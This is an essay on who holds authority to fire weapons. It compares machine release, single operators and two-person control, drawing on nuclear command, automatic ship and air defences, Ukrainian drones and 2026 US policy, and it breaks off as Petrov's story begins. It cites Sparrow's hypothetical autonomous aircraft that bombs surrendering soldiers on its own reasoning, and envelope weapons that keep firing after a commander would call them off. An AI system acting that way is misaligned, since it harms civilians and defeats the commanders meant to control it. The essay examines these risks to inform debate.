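# Who may fire: autonomous systems, single operators and two-person control

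## What release authority is and the two ways it can fail

Release authority is the recognised power to decide that a weapon fires or that another irreversible action goes ahead. The holder may be a drone operator with one interceptor to launch or a head of government with a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear planners have argued since the 1950s about who should have this power and what checks should come between the decision and the launch. Now that some drones can pick out their own targets, soldiers and diplomats are having much the same argument about conventional warfare, including whether a machine should have release authority.

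### One engagement, step by step

Take a night attack on a city by Shahed-type drones, the one-way attack aircraft that Russia sends against Ukraine. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation of interceptor drones meant to stop them. As Outlook India (2026) reported, the operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the incoming drone and attacks it. Militaries call the whole sequence the kill chain. Broken into its parts, it looks like this:

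| Step | What happens | Who can hold the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks an object out of the background | Usually a machine, sometimes a lookout |
| Track | Software joins successive readings into a course and speed | Usually a machine |
| Identify | The object turns out to be an attack drone, a friendly aircraft or a flock of birds | A machine, one person, or two people comparing evidence |
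| Decide | The choice falls on this object, now | A machine, one person, or two people who must agree |
| Authorise | The holder of release authority gives the command | One person, two people who must agree, or a machine with standing permission from the moment of activation |
| Fire | The interceptor launches and closes in | A machine, one person, or two people if the launch takes two sets of hands |
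| Abort | Somebody or something calls off the attack before impact | A machine, or any person with a working link and enough time |

In a small drone unit, one person may decide and authorise in the same second, so it is easy to mistake the two steps for one. In nuclear forces, the steps are separate. A president decides, and a crew that took no part in the decision checks the codes and launches.

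An operator who approves a shot because the screen shows a hostile track holds release authority, but the identification behind the approval came from software. Requiring two people to agree makes any step harder, including aborting, so a designer who wants caution will require two people to authorise a shot but only one to abort it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military and policy writers sort weapons by where a person stands in this sequence. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets after activation, and nobody can intervene. The difference between "in" and "on" is clearest when the operator does nothing, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the radio link. A weapon with a human in the loop then holds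 its fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots.

States have not agreed on these labels as legal categories, and official definitions divide weapons differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the labels to the classes in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, so it has a human in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon has a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls any weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. That definition seems to include supervised weapons, since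 they need no further human act to fire.

The same machine can also move between classes without any change to its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the aircraft can carry out an entire mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop.

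Even "in the loop" is unclear in some cases. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the group, but the Pentagon's definition doesn't settle whether that selection still covers a single tank that has driven off on its own.

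According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new doctrine describes humans initiating actions as current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present and the passage on AI initiating actions concerns future systems. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that in June the White House ordered Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

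International law has not settled the matter either. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for over a decade. In November 2026 the parties to that treaty agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did so without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes this weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

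### Authority and ability

A person can have the legal or political authority to fire a weapon without the physical ability to do it, or the ability without the authority. As Lewis and Tertrais (2019) write in *Pressing the Button*, an article based on their study of the nine nuclear-armed states, "Authority is not the same thing as ability." The American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike but cannot launch a missile alone, because a launch requires a chain of officers with keys, codes and safes.

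Other crews can fire at any moment, whether or not anyone has given them the right. This is the case under what Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, calls delegative control, where lower-level operators hold assembled weapons in peacetime with few or no coded locks on them.

The codes in a nuclear chain of command follow the same division. An authentication code proves that the sender of an order is entitled to give it. An enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead, so a crew with an authentic order but no enabling code cannot use the weapon.

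Safety rules mostly work by limiting the ability to fire, because a rule about authority restrains only the people who respect it. An officer who means to fire without orders already knows they lack the authority. Such an officer is stopped by a lock whose code somebody else keeps, or by a second key out of reach. Lewis and Tertrais explain that the two-person rule divides the ability to act among several people, which makes it more likely that weapons go off only on the order of the proper authority.

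The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes how control of certain nuclear weapons was divided within NATO. American units kept custody of the weapons, while allied units had the systems to deliver them. The Americans would hand over a weapon only after a valid order had arrived through both the NATO and the American channels.

Engineers can design a weapon so that it is unable to release itself. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes a switch called a stronglink, which blocks the firing circuit in a modern US warhead until it receives a unique pattern of electrical pulses representing human intent. The rules forbid storing that pattern in the weapon. A person has to enter it, so the warhead has no means of releasing itself. The Altius drone, by contrast, has the means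 and lacks only permission, which a commander could grant or withdraw without changing its hardware.

Controls on ability don't stop a valid order that is a terrible mistake, though, because they are designed to let valid orders through and block everything else. Lewis and Tertrais doubt that crews would refuse such an order, because military discipline means they would carry out a launch order in the vast majority of cases, and in a crisis they might carry out even an irrational one.

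### False release, missed release and the always/never dilemma

Release can fail in two ways. A false release is firing when one should not have, for example if the crew of the Ukrainian interceptor brought down a rescue helicopter. A missed release is failing to fire when one should have, for example if the crew hesitated over an odd radar track and a Shahed hit an apartment block.

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem of avoiding both failures with nuclear weapons the always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. The US Department of Defense's handbook mentions an "always/never rule" as insiders' shorthand and gives numerical limits for the "never" half. In normal conditions, before a warhead has received its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed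 one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a crash, a fire or another abnormal event, before the enabling signals, the limit is one in a million per event.

Those limits cover accidents, but not signals sent by somebody who is entitled to send them and has misread the situation. The always/never formula has the same gap. If a president orders a strike because of a false alarm and the missiles fly as designed, the launch satisfies "always" and does not violate "never". It would still be a false release, and probably the worst one imaginable. So "false release" covers more than violations of "never". It includes accidents, launches by someone without authority, and authorised launches based on an error. Missed release is also broader than a failure of "always", because it includes an order that a leader should have given and did not.

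Most measures against one failure raise the risk of the other. The standard example is predelegation, in which a leader gives subordinates authority in advance, for use under stated conditions. President Eisenhower authorised such instructions in 1957 for cases in which there was no time to get a decision from the president. As Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, predelegation is meant for use when all contact with the capital has been lost, so the commander must already hold everything needed to issue a legitimate launch order. That also enables the commander to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down. Predelegation therefore guards against a missed release after a surprise attack, but at other times it depends on the commander's integrity.

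Tight oversight increases the opposite risk, that of a missed release. Arceneaux points out that extra layers of control over readying and using weapons slow the response to an attack and leave the arsenal more exposed to an enemy who strikes first at the weapons or the leadership. Someone other than the leader must eventually deliver the weapon, and he argues that states differ in when they hand over the ability to use it. They do so in peacetime under delegative control, early in a crisis under conditional control, and only late in a crisis under assertive control. An earlier handover reduces the danger of a missed release but increases the danger of a false one.

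Training can also affect the balance. A commentary in War on the Rocks saw nothing wrong in principle with a proposal that nuclear operators train for a surprise attack, but warned that such training might bias release procedures towards "always" and so raise the risk of an unnecessary nuclear war.

The trade-off is steeper for some measures than for others. American warheads contain weaklinks, parts that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fail early in a fire or a crash. A burnt warhead is therefore safe but unusable, and since no war plan depends on burnt warheads, the loss to "always" is slight. Better identification can reduce both failures at once, because an operator who can tell a Shahed from a helicopter will make fewer mistakes of either sort. The trade-off is steepest for measures that add or remove a consent, a lock or a delay without changing the quality of the information.

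Feaver and Geers add a further demand, that nuclear weapons should be under stricter civilian control than any other weapon. They observe that some steps taken to meet it make the always/never conflict worse. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, asked which aims should take priority when they conflict, and concluded that the answers have changed since the Cold War.

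### Two meanings of "positive control"

For the two-person position, positive control means that nothing is released unless an affirmative, authenticated order arrives. American official usage is similar but somewhat wider, since it also covers custody. The Department of Defense's handbook calls for weapons to be "safe, secure, and under positive control" throughout their lives, and the 1996 manual adds that this requirement does not change in war.

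Some writers on nuclear command use "positive control" differently from the Pentagon. They use it for the "always" half of the dilemma, the assurance that weapons will fire when ordered, and use "negative control" for the "never" half. A coded lock on a bomb therefore strengthens positive control in the Pentagon's sense, but negative control in theirs. If the code fails to arrive in time, the lock also weakens positive control in their sense.

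### Where the three positions part

Defenders of machine release hold that a system may fire on its own, within limits people have set beforehand, when waiting for approval would do too much harm. Defenders of a single decision-maker hold that one identifiable person should approve each release and answer for it. Defenders of two-person control hold that nobody should be able to fire alone or without an authenticated order.

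They disagree partly about facts, such as how much time an engagement leaves for a person to think, and whether a human who checks a machine or a colleague tends to catch the other's errors or repeat them. The answers may differ between a ship with an incoming missile seconds away and a missile crew in peacetime. Other disagreements are about values, and even perfect data would not settle them. These include whether a false release is worse than a missed one for the weapon at hand, and by how much; what the system should do when the link to the decision-maker is lost; and who is responsible for the deaths when a machine chose the target, or when two people each relied on the other.

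## The case for letting a machine fire without approval

Navies and armies have let machines fire without approval for each shot since at least the 1980s, mostly to stop incoming missiles. People who want to give machines more authority to fire start from these defensive weapons because few people want to give them up. They argue that the reasons for accepting them also apply elsewhere: some attacks are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve every shot, radio links fail, and people under fire are frightened and tired.

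### How automatic defensive modes work

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles. It has one radar to search and another to track. The crew chooses beforehand between manual and automatic mode. In manual mode, the console shows a target and an operator must press the fire button. In automatic mode, the software measures each object's speed, range and course, calculates whether it is heading for the ship, and opens fire if the object fits the profile of a threat. The radar then tracks both the bullets and the missile, and the software corrects the aim by the gap between them. An operator can stop the gun with a hold-fire control or switch it back to manual.

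The Phalanx gun reaches only about 1.5 km. A missile at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 5 seconds, and one at 900 metres per second takes less than 2. Somebody watching the screen would hardly have time to notice a mistake, let alone correct it. The earlier decision to put the gun in automatic mode is therefore the one that matters. It matters even more because the Phalanx classifies objects by how they move and cannot query an aircraft's identification transponder.

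Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, connects a long-range radar to several types of missile. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The crew controls it by writing "doctrine statements", if-then rules about radar tracks. A rule might cover anything that comes from the direction of an enemy coast, flies below a certain height and closes on the ship above a certain speed. In the less automatic modes, a person still has to approve the launch. In Auto-Special mode, the system launches a missile at any track that meets the conditions. The crew can still block every launch with a separate switch that cuts the firing circuit.

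Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, works in a similar way. Its crew sets what to defend, where friendly aircraft may fly and which kinds of flight behaviour count as hostile. The computer then classifies the objects it tracks and ranks them by urgency. In semi-automatic mode, a person must order each engagement, while in automatic mode the computer launches unless the crew steps in. American air defence procedure has two orders to stop firing. "Cease fire" ends new launches but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to stop the missiles in flight, if the system allows it.

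All three weapons have a human on the loop in their automatic modes. Patriot and Aegis crews have mistakenly shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. Supporters of automatic modes answer that a ship that waits for approval to fire may not survive an attack.

### The time budget

The strength of that answer depends on how many seconds a crew has. The curve of the Earth hides a missile that skims the waves until it is fairly close to the ship. A radar can detect a low object at a distance of up to roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) km, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. For an antenna at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, that is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 km. A missile detected at that distance arrives in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 28 seconds if it flies at 900 metres per second.

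The crew has only part of that time to decide. This example assumes that the software needs 6 seconds to form a reliable track, and that an interceptor flying at 900 metres per second must meet the missile at least 3 km from the ship. The faster missile reaches the 3 km line 24.4 seconds after it is first detected. The interceptor needs 3.3 seconds to get there, so it must launch within 21.1 seconds of detection. Tracking takes 6 of those seconds, which leaves about 15 for a person to decide. The table gives the same calculation for the slower missile and for a Shahed-type drone.

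| Threat | Arrival from 25 km | Time left for approvals | Approvals by one operator at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m/s | 500 s | 431 s | 86 |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 83 s | 64 s | 12 |
| Missile at 900 m/s | 28 s | 15 s | 3 |

One operator therefore has time to approve a shot at a single missile, even a fast one, but not in a saturation attack, when an attacker sends more missiles at once than the defence can handle. The operator would need 100 seconds to approve shots at twenty missiles that arrive together, which is longer than even the slower ones take to reach the ship.

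A navy could add operators, but against the fast missiles it would need seven, each assigned separate targets. Or one person could approve firing on the whole raid in 5 seconds, however many missiles there are. But that person would no longer be judging individual objects, so giving approval would be much like switching on the automatic mode.

The same arithmetic does little to justify automatic fire against slow drones. An operator facing twenty Shaheds has several minutes to spare, and the crew would run out of time only if nearly ninety came at once. The argument is also weaker when one's own side chooses the moment of attack. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, defends autonomous attacks on enemy warships in the Taiwan Strait partly on the grounds that those ships' missiles could outpace any human operator. The missiles'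 speed is a good reason to shoot them down automatically, but the ships move at perhaps 15 metres per second, so a commander would often have time to approve an attack on each one, provided the radio link works.

### Jamming and terminal autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones often lose the radio link to their pilots. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Most small attack drones send video to a pilot by radio and receive steering commands in return, so both armies place jammers near likely targets to interfere with the signal. The link is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. Hills and buildings may also block the signal as the drone descends.

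The usual remedy is terminal autonomy. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target and marks it on the video image. Software on the drone then finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers towards it, so the attack can continue after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a unit uses five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would explain why armies want the technology.

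Terminal autonomy gives a machine less authority than the name suggests, because the pilot has already chosen a particular truck and the drone only finishes the attack. But the pilot gives up the power to abort. If a bus pulls in front of the truck after the link has failed, nobody can call the drone off.

The harder case is a drone that loses its link before the pilot has marked a target. Its designers can program it to turn back, fly on to fixed coordinates, or search for anything that looks like a tank. Only a drone that searches for its own target has release authority. The Ukrainian interceptors described earlier don't have it, because an operator picks their targets.

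Drones can also withstand jamming without being autonomous. Both armies fly some that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. Fibre therefore works for many attacks near the front, while the case for autonomy is stronger at long range or when one pilot has to manage many drones. Applied to nuclear forces, the argument that weapons should be able to fire when communications are lost leads to automatic retaliation, in which silence from the capital could help trigger a launch.

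### Arkin's case for ethical autonomy

Speed and jamming are reasons to let a machine fire without approval even if machines judge worse than people. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that machines might come to judge better. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he compared future robots with soldiers as they actually behave under stress. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily.

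Much of Arkin's argument is about self-preservation. A soldier who glimpses someone in a doorway holding a long object may shoot at once, because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no life to lose, so its programmers can make it hold fire until the person shoots, and the army can accept losing it. A robot also has no desire to avenge a dead friend. Arkin added that people under stress tend to discard information that conflicts with their expectations, and he thought software could avoid this.

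Soldiers' accounts give this picture some support, even when the soldier draws the opposite conclusion. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform the person who decides. The story doesn't show that a machine alone would have done better, because the reports all agreed and a machine relying only on them might also have fired.

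Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software placed between the system that proposes a shot and the weapon that fires it. The governor holds a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and a list of obligations taken from the mission's orders. It permits a shot only if the shot breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

The logic is simple, but it depends on accurate descriptions. A rule against shooting the wounded is useless if the cameras can't distinguish a wounded man from one lying in ambush. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He doubts that more data or computing power will solve this, because he thinks such cases call for judgement about intentions and context. Arkin was more hopeful, but he did not claim the technology was ready. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until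 such weapons could meet his standard, but opposed a permanent ban.

His argument is hard to combine with the argument from speed. A robot on patrol can wait, even if it gets shot, but a Phalanx protects a ship full of sailors and is useful because it fires early.

### The envelope argument

Many critics object to giving a machine the authority to kill, however well it performs. One reply is that the machine never has sole authority. Before activating the weapon, a commander sets where and for how long it may operate and what type of target it may attack. On this view, the commander has already decided to attack whatever matches the target description within those limits, and the machine carries out that decision.

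The Blaze's column bases its version of the case on the weapons control statuses that American air defence crews have used for decades. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Soldiers don't request permission for every shot under the looser statuses, because the commander makes the controlling judgement when choosing the status. The column would apply the same system to machines, allowing "weapons tight" or even "weapons free" against warships in the Taiwan Strait but requiring "weapons hold" in the middle of Tehran, where a person would have to authorise each engagement.

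The surroundings matter so much because the expected number of mistakes rises with the number of objects in the envelope that are not lawful targets. If *n* such objects enter the envelope, and the software mistakes each one for a target with probability *p*, the expected number of mistakes is *n* × *p*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the expected number is 0.005 for five merchant ships and 100 for 100,000 residents of a city. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because people in a street are harder to tell apart than ships at sea.

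Ramos largely agrees about the easier settings. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, and objects to their use in close combat on the ground. But how easy a setting is can change over time. The Taiwan Strait is normally one of the world's busiest shipping routes, but the column's example assumes a declared conflict zone that most civilian ships have left.

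The main objection to the envelope argument is that nobody can foresee every case inside an envelope. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on any warship with a certain radar signature for the next six hours. Two hours later, one of those ships signals that it is surrendering, or the two governments agree to a ceasefire. A ship may then still match the description even though the commander, if asked, would refuse to attack it. Agreeing to attack a category of ships therefore does not mean agreeing to attack every ship in it.

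Supporters can reply that war has always involved decisions of this kind. An artillery officer who shells a wood doesn't know who is under each tree, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour after somebody approves its target. Commanders can also set tighter limits on when and where the weapon may fire. A surrender or ceasefire is much less likely during a ten-minute authorisation than a six-hour one, and a working link lets the commander cancel the attack if something changes. Designers can also make the weapon hold its fire when the evidence is ambiguous.

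This reply works well for small envelopes. A Phalanx covers 1.5 km around one ship, and almost anything that flies at the ship at missile speed is a threat. The reply works less well as the envelope grows, because the commander knows less about what the weapon will encounter. Even if a human approved an envelope that covered an entire front for a month, the software would determine almost entirely whom to kill.

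The arrangement resembles predelegation, with a machine in place of the subordinate officer. A machine won't exceed its instructions out of anger or ambition, as an officer might. But an officer may notice that the reason for the instructions has lapsed, while a machine can detect only what its designers equipped it to detect. It can also repeat its mistakes. If the software misidentifies one type of ferry as a warship, it may attack every ferry of that type in the envelope before anybody intervenes.

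### American policy in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon moved towards letting machines fire without approval, at least in its plans. Its April targeting doctrine, in which AI would initiate actions while humans monitor, relies mainly on the argument from speed. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine states that the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". A Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* reports that some senior defence leaders similarly believe the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

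The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon approved the doctrine without public disclosure, and the newest public edition dates from 2018.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A Phalanx in automatic mode does both, so the statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older rule-based software like the Phalanx's. Another official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive's original version had no such requirement, as CSIS pointed out in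 *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

Anthropic, an AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, holds that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March for refusing to drop contract safeguards against such uses.

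On 5 June, President Trump signed the memorandum behind the revision of Directive 3000.09. That memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition, because the definition doesn't mention approval before a shot. The memorandum also bars any company from being able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

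A week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a rapid rewrite would pose to American troops and allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The 90-day deadline for revising the directive fell on 3 September 2026. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest known text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. The second explanation is plausible given the secrecy around the April doctrine and the memorandum's order for a classified annex. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the yearly reviews put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time,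 so even a published revision might soon be replaced.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations.

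The command did not yet exist in early December, and it is unclear what it needs from Congress. Vincent wrote that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), argues that the president can create the command under existing law, but that the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

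The command's approved mission is to build, integrate and sustain unmanned forces at low cost. The mission does not change who may authorise a shot, but it could affect that question indirectly, because a military with far more drones than pilots will have a strong reason to let each person supervise many of them.

The United States has also resisted international limits on machine release. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report from September, American and Russian delegations had draft UN rules changed to remove requirements that humans verify AI-selected targets and that the systems operate "predictably" and "reliably". The last two requirements matter especially to the envelope argument, because a commander can hardly claim to have decided in advance what an unpredictable weapon would do.

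The kind of human monitoring in the April doctrine also needs people and equipment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

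## The case for one accountable human decision

Some people want a human to approve each shot because the laws of war call for judgement about the circumstances of an attack, somebody has to answer for a wrongful death, and a person can refuse to fire when the data look right but the situation doesn't. Their argument doesn't depend on humans shooting better than machines. Many of them accept that software reacts faster and may come to recognise a tank more reliably than a tired soldier does.

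### Judgement in context

International humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Lawyers call these duties distinction, proportionality and precaution.

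Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the three basic duties as binding.

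Software can probably handle distinction when the targets are tanks or radars, which don't look much like anything civilian. People are harder to classify, because their legal protection depends on what they are doing. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his sheep, and a soldier gains protection the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

Proportionality is harder still, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on facts that a camera can't record. If an ammunition truck is parked beside a family's house on the eve of an enemy offensive, a commander might reasonably conclude that destroying the truck justifies the danger to the family inside. If the enemy then calls off the offensive, destroying the truck would bring much less military advantage and the attack may be unlawful, even though a drone overhead would film the same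 scene before and after the change.

ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that users of an autonomous weapon likely will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, a user can't weigh the harm of a particular strike against its advantage.

The best reply, drawn from the envelope argument, is that a commander can exercise the judgement the law requires before activating the weapon. In crowded places the commander can set a strict limit, such as no attack within 200 metres of a house, so that the weapon wouldn't have to weigh harm to civilians against the military value of a target. The limit would also rule out attacks on some lawful targets.

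A quick approval may also involve very little judgement. A ship's operator who spends 5 seconds on each incoming missile can catch only obvious mistakes. So the legal argument is strong when civilians are nearby and there is time to think about them, but weak for a Phalanx. It doesn't show that the law always requires a human to approve each shot separately.

### Somebody to answer for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the accountability argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). His premise is that a war can be just only if we can justly hold somebody responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft is working properly and has its own reasons for the attack, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

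Sparrow considers whom we could blame. The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, in which case the military accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience will also do things its programmers neither wrote nor foresaw. The commander ordered the mission, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame a commander for a choice that the orders didn't determine. He argues that we can't hold the machine responsible either, because that involves being able to punish it, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.

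Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control each killing, yet are too young to bear full responsibility for it. Other writers call the result a responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that sending such weapons to war would be unethical.

In *Box V* (March 2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed a passage in a draft UN text under which responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The passage doesn't settle which human should be accountable.

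The commander who chose to use the weapon is an obvious candidate for blame. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is to blame if it bites a child, even though nobody could have predicted which child. Sparrow's objection is strongest against a machine with something like a mind of its own, and today's weapons are far from that. A drone that attacks whatever matches a target description has a measurable error rate, and a commander who knows the rate and launches anyway has taken a risk with other people's lives.

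Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller go further in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. On that view, a robot could be permissible if it exposed civilians to less danger than human soldiers would, even when some of its mistakes were nobody's fault.

A human decision can also leave a court with nobody to convict, because a soldier who kills a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake has usually committed no crime. But accountability doesn't require a conviction. After his platoon fired at the wrong location in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His superiors could then question him about what he saw and why he believed it, and could retrain him or remove him from command. An investigator can examine a machine's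 logs, but the machine can't explain its decision or take the blame for it.

Holding one person accountable for a decision to fire only works if that person had real control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little power to prevent it. She compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who has three seconds, one screen and no independent information can approve a shot without deciding very much. The accountability argument therefore supports giving the person named as responsible the time and evidence to decide, and the freedom to say no.

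### The power to refuse

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, gives an example of refusal in *Army of None*. In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a ridge near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border when a girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats. The soldiers later realised that she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. Scharre thinks the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting, but nobody on the team suggested it.

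A robot that applied the law as Scharre reads it might have fired. After reading his story, its programmers would probably add a rule against shooting children, but they can only write rules for cases they have thought of. A person can refuse to follow an order or fire on a target even in a case that nobody anticipated.

The power to refuse can also do harm, because a gunner who distrusts a correct radar track may let a real missile through. Refusal prevents false releases but also causes some necessary ones to be missed, so how useful it is depends on how well founded the person's doubts are.

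People also don't refuse often. Ramos trusted reports that turned out to be wrong. Armies train soldiers to act on orders and reports, and psychologists have found that people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which is known as automation bias. A weapon built to hold its fire when two sensors disagree already has a crude form of refusal.

### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

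The most famous refusal to believe a machine took place in Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where the Soviet Air Defence Forces used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old engineer. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, especially to David Hoffman of The Washington Post for *"I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut"* (1999) and to Pavel Aksenov of the BBC for *Stanislav Petrov: The Man Who May Have Saved the World* (2013).

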